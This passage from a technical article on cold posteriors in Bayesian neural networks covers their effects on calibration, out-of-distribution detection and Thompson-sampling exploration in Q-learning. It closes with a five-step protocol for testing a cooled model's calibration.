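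Full cooling works here because the border pixels are irrelevant to the digit. If a new input feature did affect the outcome, shrinking its weights towards zero would remove its effect from the predictions and make them overconfident. This was the case in the linear example with all the training data on one line, where inputs at right angles to that line needed no cooling, or even needed warming.

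The MNIST experiment compared accuracy, not calibration, across temperatures. A classifier that is right 60% of the time on noisy images is well calibrated if its confidence is about 60%. A cold posterior that resembles ordinary training may be far more confident than that. Even on clean CIFAR-10 images, an ordinarily trained network was very overconfident.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested how well the confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10 separates CIFAR-10 images from others. They scored each method by the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image receives higher confidence than a random image from the other dataset. HMC scored 0.88 and the deep ensemble 0.85 against photographs of house numbers, and 0.857 and 0.853 against CIFAR-100, whose images are more similar to CIFAR-10's. HMC at T = 1 was thus slightly better at detecting images from other datasets, although it was worse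 at classifying corrupted images. They ran this test only at T = 1, so it does not show how much of the advantage cooling would remove.

### Better scores in Q-learning

Overconfidence should do more direct harm in reinforcement learning, because an overconfident agent stops exploring. In Q-learning, where a network estimates the future reward of each action, a Bayesian agent can explore by Thompson sampling: it draws one network from the posterior and, for a while, chooses the actions that network rates highest. If the posterior is too narrow, the agent may never try the best action.

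Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, nevertheless found that colder posteriors scored better. They used full tempering at T = 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0, without data augmentation. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, average scores over 50 runs per setting were clearly higher at lower temperatures. This held even on Breakout, the game on which they had tuned the training settings at T = 1. On Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration, more of the 40 runs had solved the task after 200,000 episodes with an ensemble of networks at T = 0 than with the posterior at T = 1.

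Cooling can raise an agent's score while making its uncertainty estimates worse. Suppose an agent estimates that action A is worth 0.2 more than action B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under Thompson sampling it chooses B about 34% of the time. Full cooling to T = 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, and the agent then chooses B about three times in 100,000. If A really is better, the agent chooses the worse action less often and its score rises. But if the original uncertainty was right, there was a 34% chance that B was better, and the cooled agent would almost never try B to find out.

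The higher scores could reflect better value estimates, fewer wasted moves, or both, so they do not show that the cold posteriors described the agent's uncertainty better. On Deep Sea, the separate networks could still disagree at T = 0, which may have preserved enough exploration. Checking the uncertainty itself would require measuring coverage and comparing predicted returns with those the agent received.

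Van der Vaart and colleagues also found faults in the model that cooling may have been hiding. The usual likelihood assumes Gaussian temporal-difference errors, which are the differences between a network's current value estimate and an updated estimate based on the next step. Statistical tests rejected both the Gaussian and the logistic distribution for these errors in many environments. In Breakout, the noise standard deviation that gave the best scores, 1.6, did not match the observed errors. The trained weights also had heavier tails than a Gaussian prior, and a heavier-tailed Laplace prior gave better scores. Cooling makes the agent more certain of a posterior based on these faulty assumptions without correcting them.

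### When the single network wins

In Pitas and Arbel's Laplace experiments, the coldest posterior nearly always had the best accuracy, and by construction it is the ordinary trained network. As T fell, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. An arbitrary prior or a very small sample doesn't easily explain this result, because they chose the prior variance by marginal likelihood and averaged 100 samples per prediction. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with data augmentation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

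The ordinary network did not score best on every measure. Given the levelling-off, one possible compromise is to choose the warmest temperature that keeps full accuracy, in the hope that it gives better calibration than the ordinary network. Pitas and Arbel looked for such a temperature and found one only on FashionMNIST.

If extreme cooling gives the best accuracy, averaging over the posterior is not helping the model choose the right class. Keeping the trained network and rescaling its probabilities is then simpler and preserves its accuracy. An ensemble of separately trained networks is worth trying if the model will receive unusual inputs.

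Weight uncertainty can still be useful despite this finding. A Laplace approximation explores only the area around one optimum, whereas HMC at T = 1 beat a single network on CIFAR-10 by six percentage points. Pitas and Arbel also call it striking that the coldest samples in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments did not match the accuracy of ordinary training. Those samples came from separate cycles of the sampler, so their predictions may have kept the useful disagreement of an ensemble.

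Pitas and Arbel argue that cooling helps because Bayes' rule was not designed to guarantee good scores on new data. Theorems called PAC-Bayes bounds do give such guarantees. They limit the error on new data using the training error and the KL divergence from the prior, and the tightest contain a free parameter that plays the role of 1/T. These bounds are often loose for neural networks, as Pitas and Arbel acknowledge, so the bounds justify having a temperature but don't reliably determine its value.

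In one experiment, Pitas and Arbel held the temperature fixed and centred the Laplace approximation on different trained networks. Test accuracy changed, although the data and the likelihood stayed the same. A temperature that suits one training run may therefore be too cold for the next, so retraining the network is a reason to repeat the calibration tests.

### A test protocol for a cooled model

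1. **Fit the comparisons.** Alongside the cooled model, fit the same model at T = 1 and an ordinary network. Use at least three starting points for each.
2. **Test calibration on untouched data.** For regression, compute mean z² and coverage at several levels. For classification, compute the signed gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. Mean z² clearly above 1, coverage clearly below target, or confidence clearly above accuracy means that the model is overconfident, even if its NLL has improved.
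3. **Test unusual inputs separately.** Sort the data by an important feature, leave out the middle third during training and score the model there. For images, add noise or corruptions of increasing strength. Record confidence as well as accuracy.
4. **Measure the remaining disagreement.** Compute the predictive variance within each run and across all runs, without observation noise. If the pooled variance is much larger, keep several runs in the final model. If both are close to zero, compare the model with the ordinary network to see whether the extra samples are worth having.
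5. **Act on the pattern of errors.** If the model is overconfident everywhere by a similar factor, raise T or rescale its predictions. If it is overconfident only on unusual inputs, try an ensemble or a warmer posterior and repeat step 3. If the errors are already large on the training data, fix the model or the inference before adjusting T again.
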